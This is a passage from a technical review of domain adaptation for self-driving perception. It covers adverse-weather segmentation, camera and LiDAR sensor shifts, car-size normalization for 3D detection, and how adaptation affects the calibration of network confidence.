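The reward needs no target labels, so it has the same weakness as class-by-class alignment. The method computes a target class's average feature from the pixels that the network assigns to that class. If the network consistently labels snow-covered road as sidewalk, the averages for road and sidewalk can be well separated and still wrong.

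HeuSCM scored 72.9 on the test images, 0.3 more than CoDA. It builds on Refign, which already scored 72.1, so the order learned by its scheduler added less than 1 point. With an older backbone, HeuSCM scored 58.7 on the test images and Refign scored 48.0, but on the validation images they scored 56.1 and 55.8. If the scheduler had caused the gain of almost 11 points on the test images, it should have added more than 0.3 points on the validation images.

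### Restoring the image

Another approach removes the fog or darkness from the image before or during segmentation. Restoration models learn what clear images normally look like and fill in plausible detail where the camera recorded too little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ultra* that this can produce textures and structures that were never in the scene, which then lead the segmentation to assign wrong classes with high confidence. They also warn that the two tasks can reinforce each other's errors. If the restoration draws a false kerb, the segmentation may label a sidewalk next to it, and that label then guides the restoration to sharpen the kerb.

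Ultra tries to interrupt this loop by testing each exchange before accepting it. For the step from restoration to segmentation, it works as follows:

1. The restoration branch proposes a change to the segmentation features.
2. The method makes two copies of the features, with and without the change, and simulates one training step on each.
3. It compares the resulting losses. The loss combines the entropy of the predictions with their fit to trusted pseudo-labels.
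4. If the changed copy has the lower loss, the method accepts the change to a degree between 0 and 1. Otherwise it rejects it.

A similar test controls how much segmentation influences restoration. Neither test can show whether an object is really there. If the network confidently predicts a sidewalk that doesn't exist, the prediction has low entropy, and the loss is also low if the pseudo-labels contain the same sidewalk.

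Ultra reached 73.0 on ACDC with HRDA. With the DAFormer backbone, running restoration and segmentation side by side gave 65.0, and all the components that control the exchange between them added a combined 0.6. Wang, Li and colleagues do not count the invented structures the method prevents, and their measure of restoration quality uses no reference image, so it cannot show whether a restored object existed. The method helped two existing detectors adapt from clear images to ACDC, raising AP50 from 30.8 to 34.2 for one and from 32.1 to 33.4 for the other.

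### Simulated and generated weather

Generated weather avoids the need for pseudo-labels, because a clear image keeps its labels when software adds fog or darkness. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, combine three ways of generating it. They replay the same simulated traffic in CARLA in clear and bad weather, which gives exactly matched pairs. A diffusion model makes the simulated images more realistic and adds snow, which CARLA lacks. An image translator trained on the pairs then converts real clear photographs from ACDC into bad-weather ones.

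Diffusion models also add content that is not in the source image. Shapiro and colleagues therefore use the simulated image wherever the diffusion model is unreliable, for instance on bicycle riders. In a detection test, the best detector used no diffusion, and adding diffusion-made images to the simulated ones lowered average precision from 29.9 to 20.6 with one diffusion model and to 29.5 with another.

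For segmentation, they started from REIN, a large pretrained network with small trainable adapters, and tuned it on ACDC's labelled clear images. The table shows mIoU on the validation images after they added further training data.

| Added training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 83.3 | 60.6 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
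| Augmentation and generated weather | 83.4 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Real bad weather with labels | 85.5 | 62.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

In bad weather, the generated images added nothing to ordinary augmentation (simple changes to colour, blur and brightness). Neither helped in fog. In snow, training on real labelled images raised the score by 5.6 points, while generated images raised it by 0.9. The benefit of the generated images was most evident in clear weather, and Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the mix of training images may explain this. Scores at night stayed more than 16 points below those in every other condition, even with real labels.

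The table also shows how much large pretrained networks have changed the problem. Without any bad-weather training images, REIN scored higher in fog than in clear weather. But its baseline had been trained on labelled images taken with ACDC's own camera in the same country, so it faced a smaller shift than a network trained only on Cityscapes.

### False sky and false road

Li and colleagues report a mean IoU of 75.7 on ACDC with a DINOv3 backbone, the highest among the adaptation methods they compare. The mean doesn't show the large errors on classes that should be easy. The next table shows IoU for four classes on the ACDC test images, from the comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Wang, Chen and colleagues.

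| Method | Road | Sky | Vegetation | Person | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only (DeepLabv2) | 71.9 | 44.2 | 67.9 | 43.1 | 38.0 |
| DAFormer | 58.4 | 51.3 | 74.8 | 58.2 | 55.4 |
| MIC | 90.8 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| CoDA | 93.1 | 95.4 | 87.3 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| HeuSCM (with HRDA) | 93.6 | 96.4 | 88.7 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| ICM | 90.2 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |

ICM has the best mean score and the best score for people, but it is 18 points behind CoDA on sky. Of the pixels that are sky in either the label or the prediction, ICM gets about 23 per cent wrong and CoDA about 5 per cent. Self-training can make such errors worse. DAFormer raised the mean score by 17 points over the older source-only network but lowered the score for road by 13.

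IoU alone does not show which class was mistaken for which. Li and colleagues say the network confuses sky with road in fog and snow because neither has a distinctive shape. The network has to recognise them by texture, but bad weather removes it, so a white patch could be either. ICM reduced the confusion but did not eliminate it.

Matched views seem to correct these errors more reliably than a stronger backbone. In the comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues, adding matched views to DAFormer through Refign raised its score for sky from 45.8 to 95.7 and for road from 56.9 to 89.5, but its score for people rose by only 5 points. ICM does not use matched views, and its advantage is mostly in people, riders and other smaller classes, so the two approaches may complement each other.

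A strong network can match all of these results without adaptation to bad weather. Shapiro and colleagues list two, REIN at 77.6 and VLTSeg at 77.9, that used no images from the target domain. Their own version of REIN, with generated weather and ACDC's labelled clear images, reached 78.6. On this benchmark, as on game images, pretraining now contributes more than adaptation.

### Several cameras and 3D boxes

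Detecting objects in 3D from cameras is harder still, because the network must also estimate distance from images that have lost contrast. *UniDA3D* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a six-camera surround-view detector to night, rain and fog in a single training run. The detector represents each possible object with a query, a vector that collects information about one location from all the cameras.

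UniDA3D aligns these queries instead of whole images, which keeps the background out of the comparison. For each class, it averages the features of the queries that the detector assigns to that class with a confidence of at least 0.5. These averages pass through a gradient reversal layer to a domain discriminator. A second loss pulls each average towards a long-term average for its class and away from those of other classes. A teacher also supplies pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. A pedestrian the detector misses in the dark passes neither threshold, and so contributes to neither the alignment nor the pseudo-labels.

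The table shows the results at night, with average precision as nuScenes defines it.

| Training | Average precision | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 26.8 | 0.71 m |
| Self-training | 40.9 | 0.67 m |
| Query alignment | 41.9 | 0.66 m |
| Both | 45.0 | 0.66 m |

Alignment alone did slightly better than self-training alone, and adding it to self-training gained 4.1 points, compared with only 0.2 in the fog experiments of Kay and colleagues. This is one of the better recent results for alignment, though the table does not show how much of the gain came from the discriminator and how much from the second loss. The position error fell by only 5 centimetres, so most of the gain came from finding more objects or ranking them better.

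All of the weather in these tests is synthetic. Wu and colleagues made night images with an image translator, fog with the standard formula and estimated distances, and rain by drawing blurred streaks over the image. They used the same generators for the training and test images, so the detector could adapt to the generators' peculiarities. As in Foggy Cityscapes, every altered image has a clear original with the same objects in the same places, which favours alignment.

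The source data may not consist only of clear scenes either, because Wu and colleagues appear to use the whole nuScenes training set, which contains real rain and night scenes. They could have used those scenes to test on real weather, but they report results only on the synthetic versions. They acknowledge that generated images may miss sensor artefacts and mixed conditions, and that the detector's behaviour in heavy rain at night has yet to be studied.

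## Changing the sensor: cameras, LiDAR and point density

Replacing a camera or a LiDAR changes the data even if the vehicle drives the same street in the same weather. Some differences are stylistic, such as colour or sensor noise, and others are geometric, such as the same car covering more pixels or returning fewer laser pulses. Geometry matters most in 3D detection, because the network has to predict distances and sizes in metres.

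### Focal length and camera height

In the standard pinhole model of a camera, an object H metres high at a distance of Z metres appears

h = f·H/Z

pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is 50 pixels high. With f = 2,000 it is 100 pixels high, which is how the first camera would show it at 15 metres. A network that learned distances from the first camera will therefore tend to place the car at half its true distance. Resolution has a similar effect, because shrinking an image to half its width and height also halves f. This helps to explain why image scale mattered so much in the earlier swap between the KITTI and Cityscapes cameras.

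A longer focal length also narrows the field of view. For an image 1,600 pixels wide, doubling f from 1,000 to 2,000 pixels reduces it from 77 to 44 degrees, so a car in the next lane leaves the picture sooner.

The camera's mounting height changes another cue to distance. On a flat road, a point Z metres ahead appears f·c/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the camera's height in metres. With f = 1,000 and the camera at 1.5 metres, a point 50 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away. With the camera at 2 metres, a point at the same position in the image is 40 metres away.

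When a new camera has a different focal length, rescaling the images corrects the error without any training, because calibration already supplies both focal lengths. Alignment could in principle learn to compensate too, if cars appear at similar distances in both datasets.

### How many beams strike a car

A typical roof LiDAR spins a vertical fan of laser beams. The closer together the beams are, the more of them hit an object. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the vertical coverage as 28 degrees for KITTI's 64 beams and 27 degrees for nuScenes' 32. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are 0.44 degrees apart in KITTI and 0.87 in nuScenes. Keeping every fourth nuScenes beam would leave eight, 3.5 degrees apart.

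A car 1.5 metres high spans about 57.3 × 1.5/Z degrees at a distance of Z metres. Dividing this by the spacing gives the average number of beams that strike it:

| Distance | Height of the car | 64 beams | 32 beams | 8 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.3° | 9.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 40 m | 2.1° | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 60 m | 1.4° | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

An eight-beam LiDAR records no points on a car 40 metres away about four times in ten, because the car falls between two beams. If the sensor fires every 0.2 degrees as it turns, each beam that hits the back of a car 1.8 metres wide records about 13 points. A 64-beam LiDAR firing at the same interval records about 60 points on the car, while the eight-beam LiDAR records about 13 or none.

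How well a scan covers a car depends on more than the number of beams. Argoverse, another driving dataset, has 64 beams from two stacked 32-beam sensors, but Wang and colleagues note that the beams lie in close pairs, so they cover distant cars less well than 64 evenly spaced beams would. Waymo's dataset combines a roof LiDAR with four others and has about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes.

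LiDARs also record the intensity of each return, and a network that uses it can fail if one sensor stores values from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255. The sensor's height matters too. In *UADA3D*, Wozniak, Hansson and colleagues (2024) adapted detectors from cars to a delivery robot whose 16-beam LiDAR sits much closer to the ground. Before alignment, they thinned the source scans to match the target's beam count and shifted the points in both domains so that the ground was at height zero.

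Sparse scans limit accuracy even for a detector trained on them. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes that scored 21.2 on moderately difficult cars in nuScenes and 30.8 on those in Waymo, which has denser scans. They conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. Even an oracle trained on a sparse sensor's own scans may therefore score low.

### The effect of car size

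Wang and colleagues trained PointRCNN, a LiDAR detector, on five datasets and tested each version on all five. They measured car detection by average precision at an IoU of 0.7, both for 3D boxes and for boxes seen from above (bird's-eye view). The table shows results on Waymo for clearly visible cars within 30 metres.

| Training | Bird's-eye view | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| KITTI, corrected for average car size | 84.6 | 53.3 |
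| KITTI, then ten labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Waymo | 90.1 | 85.3 |

The detector lost 73 of its 85 points in 3D when it moved from Germany to the United States. It still found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. In tests on KITTI with the required IoU lowered to 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets scored about as well as one trained on KITTI.

The cause is that American cars are larger. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck more than 5 metres long, while the best-selling car in Germany was a 4-metre compact. A detector trained on KITTI therefore draws German-sized boxes around American cars. The 3D score fell much further because it also includes height. A box that lies inside the true one and is 15 per cent too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.85² = 0.72 from above, which counts as correct, but 0.85³ = 0.61 in 3D, which does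 not.

The correction, called statistical normalization, takes three steps:

1. Calculate how much the average length, width and height of cars differ between the two domains.
2. Add these differences to every labelled car in the source scans, and stretch or shrink the points inside each box to fit.
3. Train the detector further on the changed scans.

This recovered 56 per cent of the lost 3D accuracy and 88 per cent of the lost bird's-eye accuracy. It needs no labelled target scans, only the average size of local cars, which could come from vehicle registrations or sales figures. Adding the differences to the detector's output instead was unreliable. On Argoverse, it lowered the 3D score from 27.7 to 9.0 because the detector had already made its boxes somewhat larger and the addition overcorrected them.

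Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the gap was due to car size alone by giving each detected car its true dimensions and leaving its position and heading unchanged. The 3D score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1. Most of the gap therefore came from differences in car size, which making the scans look alike would not have corrected.

Regional differences in car size cause conditional shift. A LiDAR scan from behind shows a car's width and height but not its length, so the detector estimates the length from the cars in its training data. The same points can come from a 4-metre car in Karlsruhe or a 5-metre car in Phoenix. A detector trained in Karlsruhe would predict the shorter length for both, even if a discriminator could not distinguish their features.

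### Adding a discriminator to self-training

*ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) handles differences in car size without using size statistics from the target dataset. It scales each source car's length, width and height by random factors, so the detector learns that cars vary in size and has to rely more on the points. The detector then trains on its own predictions for target scans.

ST3D also learns to predict each box's IoU and selects pseudo-labels by that estimate, because a confident class prediction can come with a badly placed box. Boxes with a high estimate become labels, and those with a low estimate count as background. Training ignores the regions covered by boxes in between, so it does not treat an uncertain car as empty road. Yang and colleagues report that ST3D closed between 16 and 75 per cent of the gap to the oracle.

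*LiDAR Distillation* (2022) removes beams from dense source scans until their density matches the target's. The thinned scans keep their true labels, so this part of the method needs neither pseudo-labels nor a discriminator.

CMDA, which Chang, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *CMDA*, built on ST3D, adds both camera images and adversarial training. It works in two stages:

- **On source data,** the network converts camera and LiDAR features into maps of the scene from above. A loss pulls the LiDAR map towards the camera map, which contains more information about what objects are.
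- **During self-training,** the method cuts a wedge out of a target scan and replaces it with the same wedge of a source scan. A discriminator behind a gradient reversal layer tries to tell from each object's features which part of the mixed scan it came from. A further loss penalises uncertain features.

The adapted detector needs only LiDAR on the road. The table shows the SECOND detector's 3D average precision for cars at an IoU of 0.7.

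| Method | nuScenes → Waymo | nuScenes → KITTI | Waymo → nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 20.8 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| Car-size correction | – | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| ST3D | 27.1 | 54.1 | 20.2 |
| LiDAR Distillation | – | – | 22.9 |
| CMDA | 29.4 | 69.0 | 24.6 |
| Oracle | 54.0 | 73.5 | 34.9 |

CMDA had the highest adapted score in all three tests, but closed 92 per cent of the gap in one and only 26 and 42 per cent in the others. In the last column it also used LiDAR Distillation, which by itself scored 2.7 points higher than ST3D. Correcting car size helped little there. Both datasets contain many American cars, and they differ more obviously in the number of points on each car.

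The two datasets also label vehicles differently. Waymo has a single vehicle class, while nuScenes separates cars from trucks, buses and construction vehicles. In examples from Chang and colleagues, ST3D had trouble with this distinction and CMDA handled it better.

Chang and colleagues added the adversarial stage to ST3D without the camera stage to isolate its effect. The score for transfer from nuScenes to KITTI rose from 54.1 to 63.7, a far larger gain than Kay and colleagues got from adding alignment to self-training in their fog tests. With the stronger detector PV-RCNN, the gain shrank from 9.5 points to 2.2. When the camera stage was already in use, adding the adversarial stage raised the score for transfer from nuScenes to Waymo by only 0.8 points with SECOND and 2.8 with PV-RCNN. These gains also include the effects of mixing scans and penalising uncertainty, so the discriminator's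 contribution is unknown.

Wozniak and colleagues do not use self-training because, they argue, pseudo-labels on sparse scans can be poor enough to reduce accuracy. Their detector has separate discriminators for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Each discriminator receives the features inside a predicted box, along with the box's position and size, and the detector's confidence sets the box's weight. They report significant improvements for both cars and robots.

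As in UniDA3D, objects that the detector misses contribute nothing to the alignment. Giving the discriminator box sizes is also risky if cars are larger in one domain. The discriminator can then identify the domain from correct sizes, and the reversed gradient pushes the detector to predict more similar sizes in both domains. Random scaling of the source objects, which Wozniak and colleagues also use, should reduce this risk.

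### LiDAR as a teacher for cameras

A company may collect training data with LiDAR but sell vehicles that have only cameras. *DualCross* (Man, Gui and Wang, 2023) trains a camera network for this case. For each pixel, the network estimates how likely each distance is, then uses the camera's calibration to project the features onto a top-down map. Calibration corrects the direction of each pixel, but the distance estimate can still depend on the training camera's focal length.

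During training on the source, LiDAR supplies the true distances, and a teacher network uses them to produce features for the camera network to imitate. Two discriminators with gradient reversal align the camera features of the source and target, one for features in the image and one for features on the map. The table shows IoU for vehicles on the map.

| Training | Day → night | Boston → Singapore | nuScenes → Lyft |
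|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 6.7 | 17.6 | 19.9 |
| Wide random scaling | 10.3 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| Plain adversarial alignment | 11.2 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Alignment and LiDAR distances | 15.7 | 19.0 | 23.4 |
| DualCross | 17.0 | 20.5 | 24.4 |

On Lyft, a dataset recorded with different cameras, scaling the training images over a wide range gained 2.0 points, and plain alignment scored only 0.6 points more.

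Plain alignment from Boston to Singapore scored 4.6 points lower than no adaptation. Man and colleagues explain that the Boston scenes are all in daylight while the Singapore scenes include night, and that this mixture confuses the discriminator. When they adapted to the new city first and then to the full target data, the score rose to 18.8. Traffic in Singapore also keeps left, so matching the layout of the two maps may have done some harm.

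The night results suggest that LiDAR and alignment work better together. Adding LiDAR distances to the source-only model lowered its score from 6.7 to 6.4, but adding them to a model with scaling and alignment raised its score from 11.2 to 15.7. Man and colleagues attribute the drop to LiDAR making the source differ more from the camera-only target. They did not test LiDAR distances with scaling but without the alignment discriminators, so scaling, rather than alignment, may have made the distances useful.

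### From 32 beams to eight

In the reverse case, the camera stays the same and the LiDAR gets worse. Yang's (2026) master's thesis at TU Delft, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, reduces the nuScenes LiDAR from 32 beams to eight and compares two ways of using the camera to retrain the LiDAR part of the UniBEV detector.

Camera pseudo-labelling takes the boxes the detector finds in the camera images, discards those with low confidence, and trains the LiDAR part to reproduce the rest. Feature mapping first trains a network to predict the 32-beam LiDAR features from the camera features. It then trains the LiDAR part to produce these predicted features from eight-beam scans.

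Yang reports that feature mapping improved the mean average precision (mAP) of LiDAR alone by 5.6 per cent and pseudo-labels improved it by 13.1 per cent. Both figures are relative changes. On the scale of 100, they are gains of 1.0 and 2.3 points:

| LiDAR part | LiDAR alone | With camera |
|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 beams, not adapted | 17.6 | 39.1 |
| 8 beams, feature mapping | 18.6 | 36.8 |
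| 8 beams, camera pseudo-labels | 19.9 | 43.1 |

With LiDAR alone, removing the beams lowered the score by 40.6 points. Feature mapping recovered about 2 per cent of that loss and pseudo-labels about 6 per cent. With both sensors, pseudo-labels raised the score by 4.0 points and feature mapping lowered it by 2.3.

With both methods, the retrained detectors found more objects but placed them less accurately. The average position error for LiDAR alone rose from 0.44 metres to 0.58 with feature mapping and 0.61 with pseudo-labels. As a result, the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, fell from 39.5 to 36.5 and 37.4 respectively.

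The feature mapping is distillation, which minimises the squared difference between two sets of features and has no discriminator. Its weak result is therefore only indirect evidence about adversarial alignment. The result does show that fine geometry is hard to recover from camera features, which often spread an object along the line of sight because its distance is uncertain.

The eight-beam scans come from the same scenes as the labelled 32-beam ones, so the test doesn't include a change of location. Yang also gives no score for a detector trained on eight-beam scans with the true labels, which would show how much accuracy could be recovered. A team that knows its new sensor's beam pattern could create such scans itself, as *LiDAR Distillation* does, and should try this before either method.

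### LiDAR in rain, fog and snow

Bad weather also removes points from a LiDAR scan and adds points that belong to no object. The laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so if the fog weakens it about as much as it weakens visible light, the share that survives is exp(−2βℓ), the square of the share t in the camera fog model. With a visibility of 150 metres, a pulse returning from 50 metres has 14 per cent of its clear-weather strength, and one returning from 100 metres has 2 per cent. When returns are too weak to register, the object has a hole in the scan or disappears from it. Light reflected by droplets or snowflakes can also register as a false object close to the vehicle.

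Yoon, Jung and Yoo (2025), in *Equirectangular Point Reconstruction for Domain Adaptive Multimodal 3D Object Detection*, measured how bad weather affects VirConv-S, a leading detector that uses LiDAR and cameras. Its 3D average precision was 9.9 points lower in snow than in clear weather, 10.6 lower in rain and 12.9 lower in fog, even though its training dataset included such weather. Sharing scans between vehicles doesn't remove the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V2X-DGW*, found that the score of a system combining several vehicles' scans fell from 88.1 to 67.6 in simulated fog.

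False points usually make a distance too short, so Yoon and colleagues filter them by correcting short distances. They arrange the scan as an image with a distance at each pixel, and replace a distance with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood if the median is larger. A snowflake at 5 metres in front of a wall at 30 metres is then given the wall's distance. But the same rule would erase a distant pole or pedestrian in front of that wall if it were one pixel wide, because it would fill only three of the nine pixels.

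Radar offers another way to fill in what is missing, because its waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide and pass through fog with little loss. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, use radar to restore LiDAR features in weather that was absent from training. Their method, DCDA, adds some noise to the LiDAR features and removes it in three steps, with the radar features as a guide. Two fixed networks steer the training:

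- a detector trained only in normal weather, which has to find the labelled objects in the restored features
- a discriminator trained to recognise normal weather, which has to accept the restored features as normal

Unlike DANN's discriminator, DCDA's stops learning before the restoration network trains against it. This avoids the instability of training both at once, but the restoration network may learn to exploit the discriminator's fixed weaknesses. DCDA also uses no target data, unlike unsupervised adaptation.

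Li, Geng and colleagues trained their model on data from normal weather, rain and sleet in K-Radar, a LiDAR and radar dataset, and tested it on four other conditions. The table compares their model's 3D average precision at an IoU of 0.5 with that of L4DR, the best earlier method.

| Method | Fog | Light snow | Heavy snow | Overcast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | 36.7 | 29.6 | 21.9 | 49.9 | 34.5 |
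| DCDA | 41.9 | 35.1 | 26.3 | 65.7 | 42.2 |

The mean gain was 7.7 points, but half of it comes from overcast scenes, and clouds hardly affect a laser. In fog and snow, DCDA gained an average of 5.0 points. In a separate test, DCDA was trained on normal weather and light snow and scored 25.6 in heavy snow, while L4DR scored 16.6.

The adversarial part accounts for only a little of this. Removing either of the two fixed networks lowered the mean score in unseen weather by at most 1.3 points. Li, Geng and colleagues also replaced the step-by-step restoration with a generative adversarial network of the same size. In bird's-eye view, this version scored 65.7 in unseen weather, compared with 66.0 for the detector without restoration and 72.7 for DCDA.

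Restoring every scan raised processing time from 30 to 71 milliseconds. Using the discriminator to identify normal scans and skip their restoration reduced the average to 60 milliseconds and kept about three quarters of the bird's-eye gain. In the heaviest simulated weather, DCDA had no consistent advantage. When trained only on normal weather and light fog, it scored 12.5 in heavy snow, compared with 15.9 for InterFusion, an older fusion method. Li, Geng and colleagues explain that scans from such heavy weather retain too little structure for the method to restore.

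## Why an adapted network can be confidently wrong

A vehicle can slow down or hand control to its driver when perception gets worse, but only if it can detect the drop in accuracy. The simplest signal is the network's confidence in each prediction. In a silent failure, accuracy falls but neither this confidence nor any separate monitor shows it. Adaptation can make silent failures more likely, because some of its training losses raise confidence on target images whether or not the predictions are right.

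### Calibration and its measurement

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n)·|accuracy_m − confidence_m|

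where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions in clear weather and 100 in fog, with the same confidences:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct in clear weather | Correct in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

In clear weather, accuracy equals confidence in both bins, so the ECE is zero. In fog, the accuracies are 0.7 and 0.5, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, or 16 on a scale of 100.

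A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. If the network gave all 100 foggy predictions a confidence of 0.62, its ECE would be zero, since 62 of them are correct, but nobody could use the confidence to pick out the 38 wrong ones. In detection, ECE also leaves out missed objects. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) computes it over the boxes a detector returns, so a pedestrian the detector misses doesn't affect the result.

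### Confidence in driving networks under shift

*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of segmentation networks before and after self-training, balancing the classes so that road and sky would not dominate. The fifth column shows the adapted network after a standard correction (described below) fitted on source data.

| Source → target | Method | Source-only | Adapted | Adapted, corrected on source | Oracle |
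|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 → Cityscapes | DACS | 29.4 | 22.9 | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| GTA5 → Cityscapes | DAFormer | 21.0 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| GTA5 → Cityscapes | MIC | 18.1 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC | DACS | 44.3 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 18.4 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC | DAFormer | 32.7 | 22.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC | MIC | 25.8 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 8.8 |

Adaptation lowered the ECE in every case but left it at about twice the oracle's. Bad weather caused larger errors than the change from game images to real streets, even for the oracle.

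Detectors have the same problem. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning* reports that a detector trained on SIM10K was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, while an oracle was much better calibrated. Strong augmentation may not improve calibration. In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024), more varied training images improved accuracy in new domains but worsened calibration in both old and new ones. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, the mismatch can also vary by class, object size and part of the image, so a good average may hide overconfidence about distant pedestrians.

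### When adaptation widens the gap

An earlier study, *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020), found that adaptation made calibration worse on pictures of household and office objects in different styles. Of the methods compared, the more accurate ones had higher ECEs, and the source-only model had the lowest. The adversarial method CDAN, adapted from artistic images to clip art, was right 49.4 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 40.2. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 90 per cent.

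The two results are compatible because the change in ECE depends on whether accuracy or confidence rises more. Suppose adaptation raises average confidence from 80 to 90 per cent. If accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 15, but if accuracy reaches only 55 per cent, the gap grows to 35. Self-training brings large gains in accuracy on the driving benchmarks, so confidence can rise too without widening the gap. Li, Sun and colleagues tested only self-training methods on driving images, so their figures don't show how a domain discriminator affects a segmentation network's confidence.

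### Why calibration on source data does not carry over

The standard correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a number T before this conversion, with T chosen to give the best probabilities on labelled validation data. A T above 1 lowers confidence. The division leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the predicted class stays the same.

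Suppose a network's scores for two classes differ by 3 on a group of images, which gives a confidence of 0.95. In clear weather, the network is right on 82 per cent of such images, and a temperature of T = 2 lowers its confidence to 0.82. In fog, it is right on only 62 per cent of images with the same scores, which would require T = 6. A team with labels only for clear images would choose T = 2 and remain 20 points overconfident in fog.

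*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that accuracy usually stays higher on the source than on the target even after adaptation, so a confidence correction fitted on the source is too weak. Wang, Long and colleagues calibrated a network adapted with the adversarial method MDD on VisDA, where the source is rendered objects and the target is photographs. Temperature scaling fitted on source data lowered the network's expected calibration error only from 30.5 to 29.1, while scaling fitted with target labels lowered it to 7.4.

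TransCal gives more weight to source images that resemble the target. A classifier uses the features to estimate the probability that each image comes from either domain, and the weight is the target probability divided by the source probability. An image with a 99 per cent probability of being from the target gets a weight of 99, so a few images could dominate the result. TransCal therefore raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1; a power of 0.5 reduces 99 to about 10. TransCal lowered the ECE on VisDA to 16.1, still more than twice the value reached with target labels.

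Alignment can make TransCal's weighting ineffective, as it can in deep embedded validation. If the adapted source and target features match perfectly, every weight is 1 and TransCal reduces to ordinary calibration on the source data.

Li, Sun and colleagues use the target images more directly. They add a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each pixel, and train it in three steps:

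1. The small network softens the segmentation network's predictions.
2. A temporary copy of the segmentation network trains for one step on the softened predictions.
3. The small network changes so as to lower the copy's loss on images that mix both domains.

This reduced MIC's expected calibration error on ACDC from 18.9 to 10.6. The loss in the last step uses true labels for the source parts of the image and pseudo-labels for the target parts, so, like self-training, it can reinforce the teacher's mistakes.

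### Losses that reward certainty

MinEnt and self-training both push a network towards more certain predictions on target images. The effect is easiest to see with two classes. Let z be the difference between the scores for "pedestrian" and "background", and p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) the probability of a pedestrian. The gradient of the entropy H is

dH/dz = −z·p·(1 − p)

so gradient descent increases z if it is positive and decreases it if it is negative. If a real pedestrian in fog has p = 0.4, then z is −0.41, and each step moves p closer to zero. The network becomes surer that nobody is there.

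*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) says that entropy is the same for p and 1 − p, so minimising it cannot distinguish between two equally confident networks that give opposite labels. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) says that the entropy gradient acts much like training on pseudo-labels.

The best measurements come from test-time adaptation, where a network keeps training on the unlabelled images it receives in use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) tested a ResNet-50 classifier on photographs with 15 kinds of severe artificial damage. The table shows averages in per cent.

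| Adaptation | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Batch normalisation statistics only | 33.7 | 2.7 |
| Entropy minimisation (Tent) | 43.1 | 8.5 |
| Entropy minimisation on selected images (EATA) | 48.4 | 14.3 |
| Consistency in place of most entropy minimisation (EATA-C) | 49.5 | 5.7 |

Entropy minimisation raised accuracy but tripled the ECE, compared with updating only the batch normalisation statistics. Tent raised the ECE from 7.6 to 21.9 on low-contrast images but lowered it from 5.4 to 3.4 in artificial fog. EATA-C shows that a network can adapt accurately without becoming overconfident. It trains the network to match the predictions of a version of itself that skips some layers at random, and lowers confidence where the two disagree.

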